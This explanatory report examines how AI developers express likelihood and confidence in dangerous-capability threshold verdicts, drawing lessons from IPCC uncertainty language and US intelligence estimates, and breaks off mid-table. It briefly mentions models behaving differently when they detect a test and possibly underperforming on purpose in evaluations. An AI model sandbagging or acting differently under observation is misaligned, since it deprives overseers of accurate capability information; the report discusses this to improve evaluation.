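# Reporting Confidence in AI Capability Threshold Verdicts to Decision Makers

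## What is a capability threshold verdict, and why is it uncertain?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards, under either its own safety framework or the law. Thresholds cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Developers test their models for these abilities before release, and increasingly during training, and then issue a threshold verdict, which states whether the model has reached the threshold. Company directors, government officials, outside researchers and the public have to act on the verdict, mostly without seeing the evidence, which is often too limited to support a plain yes or no.

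Most thresholds come from company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Three of the twelve matter most here because their verdicts on leading models supply most of the wording that later sections examine.

### The definitions now in force

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The definitions stand in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the short labels, CB-1 and CB-2, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safety conclusions.)

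CB-1 concerns known types of weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a novel agent. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists, and their scarcity is now the main barrier. In the footnotes, Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and the weapon as having consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

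OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world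 systems without human help.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it needs safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified them. These definitions may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

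Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths if nobody took mitigating measures. The misuse levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation; others cover AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels for significant rather than severe risks. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to leave a safety buffer by triggering before a model reaches the critical level.

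These definitions are similar but not interchangeable. OpenAI's High level depends on whether a novice could create a known threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also requires that the novice could deploy it and that it could cause a catastrophe. The same model could therefore be High in biology at OpenAI and below CB-1 at Anthropic without either verdict being wrong. The baselines also differ. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for CB-2, compares against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

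### From test score to published verdict

OpenAI has described its process in the most detail, so our example is how it decides whether a new model is High in biology. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers start with a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and run it at its highest settings with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. For each test, OpenAI has set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached the capability.

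Staff compile the scores, with any caveats, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive might be expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behavior), a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The group weighs all the evidence it has, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not determine its finding.

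The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who can reject it or decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it or order a different course. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the results and its reasoning, with redactions. Since the summer of 2026, the company has also tightened the stages before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers.

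Anthropic reports the evidence in two documents, a system card published with each model and a risk report published every three to six months, which assesses the risk from all the company's models and safeguards together. Testers examine several snapshots of a model during training and draw on automated tests, outside experts and uplift trials, which are experiments comparing how well people do a dangerous task, or a proxy for one, with and without the model's help. Anthropic may skip the uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier. Internal experts draft the risk report, colleagues look for its weak points, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the decision afterward. Their explicit approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies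 heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

So a verdict passes through many hands, and the people who read it have different things to decide:

- An internal advisory group has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient or needs another month of testing.
- The chief executive has to decide whether to release the model, hold it, or accept the risk that remains.
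- Directors have to decide whether to let that decision stand.
- A regulator has to decide whether to ask questions or intervene.
- Outside researchers judge whether the reasoning holds up, and customers and the public decide how far to trust the product and its maker.

Few decision makers will read all the documentation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in Google's model card for that model and 217 in the safety report behind it.

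### Likelihood, confidence and action

Published verdicts often combine three statements that readers need separately. Likelihood is how probable it is that the model has reached the threshold. Confidence is the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind that judgment. Action is what the developer does in response.

Suppose evaluators estimate a 20 percent probability that model A has reached a threshold, based on a large uplift trial and two outside reviews that all agree. They give the same estimate for model B after one afternoon of automated tests. Another month of testing would probably leave A's figure roughly where it is, but it could move B's to 2 percent or 70 percent. A board that hears only "20 percent" cannot know that waiting would yield information about B but almost none about A. Hearing only "low confidence" would be even less useful, because the board wouldn't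 know whether the evidence suggests that the model has reached the threshold.

Deciding whether to act is separate from reaching a verdict, because it also depends on how burdensome the safeguards are and what they might prevent. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Anthropic points out that when the safeguards are already running, it matters less whether the model has exactly crossed the threshold, and that it may then discuss the question in less detail. This is reasonable for the engineer who has to switch the safeguards on, but an outside reader learns only what the company did, not how probable it thinks the danger is. The reader will need that probability when someone proposes relaxing the safeguards.

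### Four forms of verdict

In practice verdicts take four forms.

- *Crossed.* The developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI did for its model Astra and the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
- *Not crossed.* The developer rules the threshold out, meaning that it considers the evidence strong enough to say the model has not reached it. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 5 and CB-2.
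- *Not ruled out.* The developer says that the evidence does not support a "no", without saying "yes", as OpenAI did for Astra a few weeks before it settled on "crossed".
- *Treated as crossed for caution.* The developer applies the safeguards of the threshold without concluding that the model has reached it. This is precautionary treatment, and it is how Anthropic handled Opus 5 and CB-1.

"Crossed" and "not crossed" are claims about the model. "Not ruled out" is a claim about the evidence, and it is compatible with either a 5 percent or a 90 percent likelihood that the model has crossed the threshold. "Treated as crossed" is a claim about the developer's conduct and doesn't indicate how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold.

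The form of a verdict depends partly on what the developer has decided must be proven, so two companies with identical test results could publish verdicts that sound like opposites. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Under such a rule, limited evidence leads to "not ruled out". Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group may conclude that a model is not High if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, so the same limited evidence can lead to "not crossed".

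### Where the uncertainty comes from

Testers can't ask volunteers to build and release a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks. Someone then has to judge how strongly success on a proxy task indicates the dangerous capability itself. For example, Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 include designing RNA sequences and predicting how the shell of AAV, a virus commonly used in gene therapy, packages its contents.

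Small samples make the results uncertain. In a hypothetical uplift trial with 20 people in each group, 8 succeed with the model and 5 without it. The measured benefit is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −14 to +44.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, may fall short, so OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Mowshowitz reports much higher evaluation awareness in Gemini 4 Argon, with unclear effects on the results.

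Expert judgment fills the gaps that remain, and experts differ. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Finally, the definitions are vague. Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "significantly" helping a novice, and even careful drafting leaves room for dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping misalignment safeguards that its framework required once GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. More testing would not have resolved this disagreement, because both readings have some basis in the text. The list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use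 without that condition, but the description of the risk next to it contains the phrase about autonomy.

A developer can define a threshold more precisely, but some uncertainty will remain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the industry set shared thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Because perplexity is a number, there would be less room to disagree about how to interpret the result. But it is much less directly related to any particular harm than a test of laboratory troubleshooting, so the doubt would shift from what the threshold means to whether perplexity is a good proxy for harm.

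### The two errors and who pays for them

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A developer can miss that a dangerous model has crossed the threshold and release it with weak safeguards, or raise a false alarm and burden a harmless model with strong ones. OpenAI says it aims for tests with high recall and high precision, which means avoiding both errors. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous.

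Missed crossings and false alarms harm different people. If a developer misses a crossing, most of the harm falls on the victims of any resulting attack, who had no say in the verdict. A false alarm reduces the developer's revenue, takes up engineering time, and hurts legitimate users, such as a biologist whose ordinary question is blocked by a filter. Anthropic argues that caution can also do wider harm, because if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. That may be true, but the argument also serves Anthropic's interests, since a pause would hurt its business.

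A little arithmetic shows how unequal costs should affect the decision. Let *p* be the likelihood that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the loss from a missed crossing that safeguards would have prevented, and *F* the cost of needless safeguards. Going without safeguards has an expected cost of *pM*, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Safeguards are worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

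If a missed crossing is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, precautionary treatment is justified at any likelihood above 1 percent. It can therefore be the right choice for a model that has probably not crossed the threshold. The cutoff is higher when the required action is a halt to development, as it may be at OpenAI's Critical level, because *F*, the harm from a false alarm, is then far larger. A likelihood of 5 percent might justify extra filters but not a halt, so a decision maker needs some idea of *p* to know which action is justified.

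The people who estimate *p* work for the company that bears *F*. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's chief executive gives final approval to its risk reports. Outside checks are growing slowly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has given four independent evaluators deep access to its internal systems, but their first assignments concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards rather than whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

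## How does the IPCC put uncertainty into words?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate change research for 195 governments. Some of its findings rest on long records of measurement and others on a few recent papers, so its authors need a consistent way to tell governments how sure they are. They use calibrated language, a fixed set of words that each correspond to a published probability range or standard of evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which put likelihood and confidence on separate scales.

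### From evidence to wording

IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a proposed finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (such as measurements, model results, theory or expert judgment), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

Next they rate agreement as low, medium or high, meaning agreement across the scientific community and not just within the team writing the chapter. Agreement differs from consistency, since ten weak studies can all reach the same conclusion without convincing the field. The two ratings form a grid of nine combinations, from limited evidence with low agreement to robust evidence with high agreement.

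Authors use the grid to rate their confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula sets the level. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams looking at the same square could choose different levels. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two ratings and give no level of confidence. They should reserve low and very low confidence for areas of major concern, and explain why they are reporting the finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. "High confidence" means that the basis for a finding is good, not that the finding has, say, an 80 percent chance of being true.

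Authors consider a likelihood only after that, and what they can report depends on how well scientists understand the subject. If scientists can't measure a process or barely understand it, authors report only evidence and agreement. If scientists know the direction of a change or its rough size, authors add a level of confidence where they can. If statistics, model runs or a survey of experts can supply a probability, authors may use a term from the likelihood scale, though numbers are better when there is enough information. Confidence should normally be high or very high before authors give a likelihood, and they can then leave it unstated, so "likely" on its own also implies that the evidence is good.

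The authors explain all this in the chapter, in what the IPCC calls a traceable account. It describes the evidence, how they weighed it and what they assumed, so that a reader can trace a phrase in the summary back to the evidence and reasoning behind it.

Where the evidence is overwhelming, IPCC authors can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers. In 2007 the IPCC called it "very likely" that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. Its chair, Jim Skea, now calls the human role in climate change "unequivocal" in AFP's *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*.

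### The likelihood scale

The full scale has seven main terms and three additional ones, marked here with an asterisk, which authors may use when appropriate.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
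| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66 to 100 percent, so it includes "very likely" and "virtually certain". Authors should pick the wording that conveys the most information, so a reader may guess that "likely" means they couldn't support "very likely", but the definition doesn't guarantee this. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy, so 65 percent might still count as "likely". "About as likely as not" means roughly even odds, and authors should not use it to say that they don't know.

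For capability thresholds, the lower half of the table matters more. In the earlier example of unequal costs, safeguards were worthwhile at any likelihood above 1 percent. A board told that a crossing is "unlikely", or even "very unlikely", can't tell whether the likelihood is above or below that cutoff. Only "exceptionally unlikely" would place it below, and small trials on proxy tasks can hardly support so strong a claim.

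Climate scientists also have to report on improbable outcomes that can have large and irreversible effects, so Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails of a distribution (its most extreme and least probable values) and to use numbers where possible. They also note that readers may interpret the likelihood terms differently depending on how serious the outcome seems.

### A real finding, step by step

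The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) includes an estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The authors could draw on measurements of recent warming, on climate models and on traces of ancient climates. These are largely independent lines of evidence, which is what the 2010 rules favor, and the authors reached high confidence about the middle of the range. The quantity has a precise definition and the studies yield numerical estimates, so the authors could go on to give likelihoods. They reached three conclusions:

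- Climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence).
- It is extremely unlikely to be less than 1 °C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be greater than 6 °C (medium confidence).

In numbers, there is at least a 66 percent probability that the value lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, at most a 5 percent probability that it is below 1 °C, and at most a 10 percent probability that it is above 6 °C. The conclusion about values above 6 °C is unusual because the IPCC gave a likelihood with only medium confidence. The rules allow this if authors state the confidence explicitly. A policymaker worried about extreme warming can see that the evidence against it is weaker than the evidence for the middle of the range.

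### Why the method changed

The IPCC used to define confidence numerically. In its guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) defined very high confidence as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, high as about 8 in 10, medium as about 5 in 10, low as about 2 in 10 and very low as less than 1 in 10. The likelihood scale was almost the same as today's. Because both scales were numerical, it was hard to explain how "high confidence", at about 8 in 10, differed from "likely", at more than 66 percent.

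The three working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the group on physical science mostly used likelihood, the group on the effects of climate change used a mix of likelihood and confidence, and the group on limiting climate change used only evidence and agreement. An official who read all three volumes therefore had to learn all three approaches.

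In August 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC with six recommendations on uncertainty. The council wanted every working group to rate evidence and agreement, and to add probabilities only where appropriate. It asked authors to explain how they chose their ratings and to print percentages alongside the likelihood terms. It told them to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. It also recommended formal methods of collecting expert opinion where practical.

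The IPCC adopted most of this in the 2010 rules. It made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding and stopped defining confidence with numbers. It went less far on formal methods of collecting expert opinion, encouraging authors to use them when appropriate.

The objection to ill-defined outcomes also applies to AI. An 80 percent chance that warming will "affect" a region's farms means little, because almost any result would fit. Similarly, when a threshold depends on a vague word such as "significant", the probability of crossing it is partly a guess about how people will interpret the word. But when the IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence levels, it also lost a way to check them. Under the old definition, high confidence meant being right about eight times in ten, which someone could in principle have tested against how the findings turned out.

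The 2010 rules remain in use. The IPCC is now preparing its Seventh Assessment Report and has invited experts to comment on the first draft of the physical science volume (IPCC, 2026). The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a February workshop briefing that the panel has not formally endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements.

The rules are still in use despite a good deal of criticism. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* reports complaints that authors applied them inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between the scales are unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment instead of a transparent process that others could repeat. For research on the effects of past climate policies,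 it proposes basing confidence on systematic reviews, which search for and assess all the relevant studies by a stated method. Mastrandrea, who led the writing of the 2010 rules, is a co-author.

### How the two scales fit together

The main theoretical criticism is that the IPCC has never made clear how likelihood and confidence relate. For example, it found with medium confidence that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to be above 6 °C. This is mathematically equivalent to finding, also with medium confidence, that it is very likely to be 6 °C or below. But that range includes the values between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, where the IPCC had high confidence.

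Starting from the middle of the range also creates a conflict. The authors had high confidence that the probability of a value between 1.5 and 4.5 °C is at least 66 percent. That leaves at most about a third for all other values, so they should also have had high confidence that the probability of a value above 6 °C is at most about a third. But they assigned medium confidence to their published statement about values above 6 °C.

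A 2018 proposal in *Climatic Change* removes the conflict by attaching confidence to the whole likelihood statement instead of to the outcome alone. Assessors can then have medium confidence that the probability of a value above 6 °C is at most 10 percent, and high confidence that it is at most 33 percent, because the evidence supports this second, weaker claim more strongly.

Authors can therefore raise their confidence without more research by widening the probability range, or narrow the range by accepting lower confidence. Studies too coarse to support a narrow range can support a wide one, and experts who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on broad limits.

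For each level of confidence, the authors assemble the set of probability distributions they are willing to take seriously. The range for an outcome runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. The high-confidence set contains everything in the medium-confidence set and usually more, so its range is never narrower. Several findings about the same quantity are consistent if one series of nested sets can produce all of them.

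The proposal conflicts with the 2010 procedure, in which authors choose a confidence level before they consider likelihood. At that stage they have no probability range to widen or narrow, so they can't weigh confidence against the width of the range.

The IPCC's reports would lose information if they gave only likelihood wherever possible, as some researchers would prefer, although they would be easier to read. For example, the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, while the research behind that range grew. Someone who saw only the range might conclude that scientists had learned nothing new about climate sensitivity between 1990 and 2013.

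The trade-off can also be abused, since anyone can have very high confidence that a probability lies between 0 and 100 percent. In 2005 the IPCC was already telling authors to avoid "trivializing statements just to increase their confidence". The 2018 proposal also doesn't specify how good the evidence must be for "high" confidence, so two teams could still report different ranges at the same confidence level.

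### The trade-off in a threshold verdict

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help novices make a known biological weapon. A panel of six experts reviews an uplift trial with 20 people in each group, along with a set of automated tests. The panel assumes that the trial's proxy task is a good stand-in for real laboratory work and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. On those assumptions, the experts estimate a likelihood of 5 to 15 percent that the model has crossed the threshold. They then drop the assumptions and include every reading of the evidence that any of them considers reasonable, and the range widens to 2 to 40 percent. The developer could honestly report either of these:

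- The likelihood that the model has crossed the threshold is 5 to 15 percent (low confidence).
- The likelihood that the model has crossed the threshold is 2 to 40 percent (high confidence).

Both statements describe the same evidence, and a board should see both. Suppose that extra filters are worthwhile if the likelihood is above 1 percent, and a halt to development if it is above 30 percent. Even the wide range lies entirely above 1 percent, so the board can order the filters with high confidence. The halt is harder to decide because the narrow range suggests that it isn't justified, but the wide range extends past 30 percent, so more testing could change the answer. The board might dismiss the halt too quickly if it saw only the narrow range, but it needs that range to know that the experts' best estimate is near the bottom of the wide one.

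If the developer reported "5 to 15 percent (high confidence)", it would claim more than its evidence supports. A reader could detect this only if a traceable account listed the assumptions behind the narrow range.

### What carries over to a single model

The IPCC's wording gets much of its authority from how the panel produces it. The panel assesses research but does not conduct any (*Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment*, IPCC, 2026). It counts 664 authors and review editors for the Seventh Assessment Report and 60,000 references in the Sixth. Authors must answer every outside comment on their formal drafts, and the panel publishes both. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and Skea told AFP that they and the scientists have to agree "down to the last word and comma". A report can take three to four years.

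A developer, by contrast, runs many of the tests itself, has its own staff interpret the results, and often keeps the data private. The International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts review published research, is the AI document most like an IPCC report. The IPCC's full method would suit that report much better than it suits a system card.

The agreement rating is the hardest part to apply to AI. Climate researchers work for many institutions and can build their reputations by proving one another wrong, so their agreement is good evidence. Agreement within one company's safety team is much weaker evidence, because the team's members share an employer, data and many assumptions. A developer could instead report separately whether its different kinds of tests support the same conclusion and whether outside evaluators agree with its staff.

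AI capability verdicts also have no counterpart to the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. Approval doesn't make a finding more accurate, but governments that have accepted the wording can't easily dismiss the finding later. A regulator who first sees a verdict on the day of its release hasn't agreed to the wording and can dismiss it more easily.

A developer can use other parts of the method without a panel of governments. It can publish a traceable account, report likelihood and confidence separately, and print percentages beside the words. It can also give both the chance that the model has crossed the threshold and the chance that it hasn't, since people react more negatively to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving.

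It can also ask its experts to write down their own estimates before they meet. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They also warn that estimates can stay too close to earlier ones. This is a particular risk for a company that releases a new model every few months, because "not crossed" for the last model easily becomes the starting point for the next.

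GRADE, a medical framework, may be better than the IPCC's grid for rating the evidence behind a single verdict. It covers five weaknesses in a body of evidence: bias, inconsistency, imprecision, indirectness and selective publication. In AI capability evaluations, proxy tasks make the evidence indirect, and small trials make it imprecise. The IPCC briefing describes GRADE as complementary to the panel's guidance.

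The briefing also says that AI can't assign confidence ratings, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. Newer models may do better, but a developer would still have good reason not to let a model rate the evidence about itself.

When evidence is limited and experts disagree, IPCC authors write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. Copying this rule strictly would do harm, because close cases often meet both conditions and a board deciding whether to release a model needs some estimate, even a poor one. If the board releases the model with weak safeguards, it is acting as if the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold. A wide range with high confidence would be more useful to the board than no range.

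## How do intelligence agencies report likelihood and confidence?

An AI developer's situation is closer to an intelligence analyst's than to a climate scientist's. Analysts often must judge one hidden fact, such as whether a country has a certain weapon, before a deadline and from evidence that most readers will never see. The people they study may also be trying to deceive them. US agencies have argued since the early 1950s about how to word such judgments, and their current rules differ from the IPCC's in ways that matter for a threshold verdict.

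### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In a March 1951 estimate, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

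In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay in a CIA journal, Kent describes asking the rest of the board what probability of attack they had in mind. Each member had a somewhat different figure, ranging from 20 to 80 percent. They had debated and approved a sentence without noticing that some of them thought an attack improbable and others thought it probable. This troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. A developer's safety committee could make the same mistake if it agreed on a phrase before its members had compared numbers.

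Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first assigned numerical odds to eleven phrases, but the evidence was never good enough to support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five grades of likelihood between certainty and impossibility.

| Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
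| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent left "possible" off this scale and reserved it for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate. He didn't want analysts to put an adjective in front of it, because a phrase like "serious possibility" sounds like a statement of odds, but nobody had agreed what odds it meant. He also wanted readers to consider both sides of a probability. For example, if analysts call it unlikely that Castro will try to shoot down an American spy plane, they mean there is about one chance in four that he will.

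Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision and that many readers would ignore them. Kent conceded the second point. He gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for persuading colleagues one at a time. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* supported Kent's worry. It found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

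Kent's scale covers only likelihood. In his essay, a briefing officer says that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, because photographs show only military aircraft there. The officer adds that the other country will "probably" extend the runways sooner or later, which is little more than a guess based on the terrain. The two terms give different odds, but they don't show how much better the evidence is for the first claim.

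### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) later tried reporting both. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial to complaints from senior Pentagon officials about vague phrases such as "it is believed". The agency's director, Samuel Wilson, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

In January 1976, DIA analysts began adding a percentage and a letter to judgments in some of their reports. The percentage was the probability that the judgment was valid. The letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material, from A for high to C for low. At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers for their opinions, and 128 replied. Most respondents liked the percentages, but few liked the letters.

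The agency dropped the letters in July 1976 and extended the percentages to every major judgment in its short intelligence notices. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer in some form. Marchio has found no definitive record of why it ended, but he identifies several likely causes:

- The officials who had pushed for it left, including Wilson in 1977.
- Analysts worried that percentages would make a hunch look like a measurement.
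- Some analysts had too little training, and the agency did not consistently track how often their judgments were right.
- Many readers didn't care. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little concern about the usual wording, and nobody cited the experimental scales as a model.

The survey results probably overstate demand, since only 17 percent of the readers replied and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. But some readers valued the numbers, and Pentagon officials were still praising them in 1978. The failure to check the percentages against what happened seems the most serious problem for an AI developer that wants to copy the method. Without that check, neither the analysts nor their readers can learn whether events given a 70 percent chance happen more often than events given a 50 percent chance.

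The letters may have failed simply because readers who saw a "C" learned that the sources were poor, but not what was wrong with them or what to do about it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorize war, US agencies completed an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Its opening summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), ended with a list of confidence levels. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use any of these weapons.

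The invasion followed in 2003, and searches failed to find the weapons. The judgment in which the agencies had expressed high confidence was wrong.

The estimate did not define the three levels, according to a National Intelligence University paper released in 2024 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Without definitions, some of the ratings in the list are hard to interpret. The statement about nuclear weapons combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and "moderate confidence" might apply to either or both. "Low confidence" about when Saddam would use his weapons is attached to a question instead of a claim, so it means only that the analysts didn't know.

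"High confidence" is harder to interpret. In the same summary, the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile and lacked details on many key aspects of its programs. If confidence referred to the quality of the evidence, these gaps should have lowered it, so the phrase seems to have meant that the analysts felt sure.

The analysts relied partly on the assumption that Iraq was hiding its work, which was reasonable because it had concealed weapons work before. They had high confidence that they were failing to detect portions of the programs, so missing evidence did little to weaken their belief. But analysts who treat both the presence and the absence of evidence as signs of a weapon can never find out that they are wrong. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model may be underperforming on purpose. A low score could mean that the model lacks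 the ability or is hiding it, and evaluators need separate evidence to tell which.

Some agencies objected. The State Department's intelligence bureau considered the evidence inadequate to show that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear program. It also thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were more likely for artillery rockets than for enriching uranium. These objections appeared in the summary, but the public version was more confident. The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), published the same month, began the sentence with "Iraq has continued", which presented the judgment as a fact. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" between the two versions.

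*Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004) reports that a Senate committee later found the estimate's main judgments either overstated or unsupported by the intelligence reporting. The committee also found that the estimate had presented what analysts thought as what they knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, conceded in remarks carried by PBS that the summary should have had more caveats. He said the full text explained the doubts much better, but apparently not every reader had looked at it. Readers of a system card may likewise miss the caveats if the developer puts the verdict on page 1 and the caveats on page 150.

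### How the rules developed

In 2004 Congress ordered regular reviews of intelligence reports. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers should check whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence" in their judgments. The law does not define "uncertainties" or "confidence."

The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, soon began printing an explanatory box in them. Marchio reproduces its definitions:

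- High confidence generally means that the judgment rests on high-quality information, or that the nature of the question makes a solid judgment possible.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

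In 2007 the first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for all US intelligence analysis, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain it. But it did not define the levels, and agencies used different criteria. All of them emphasized the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "Moderate confidence" might therefore mean different things at different agencies.

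### Directive 203 today

The current version of the directive is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since been amended. It gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
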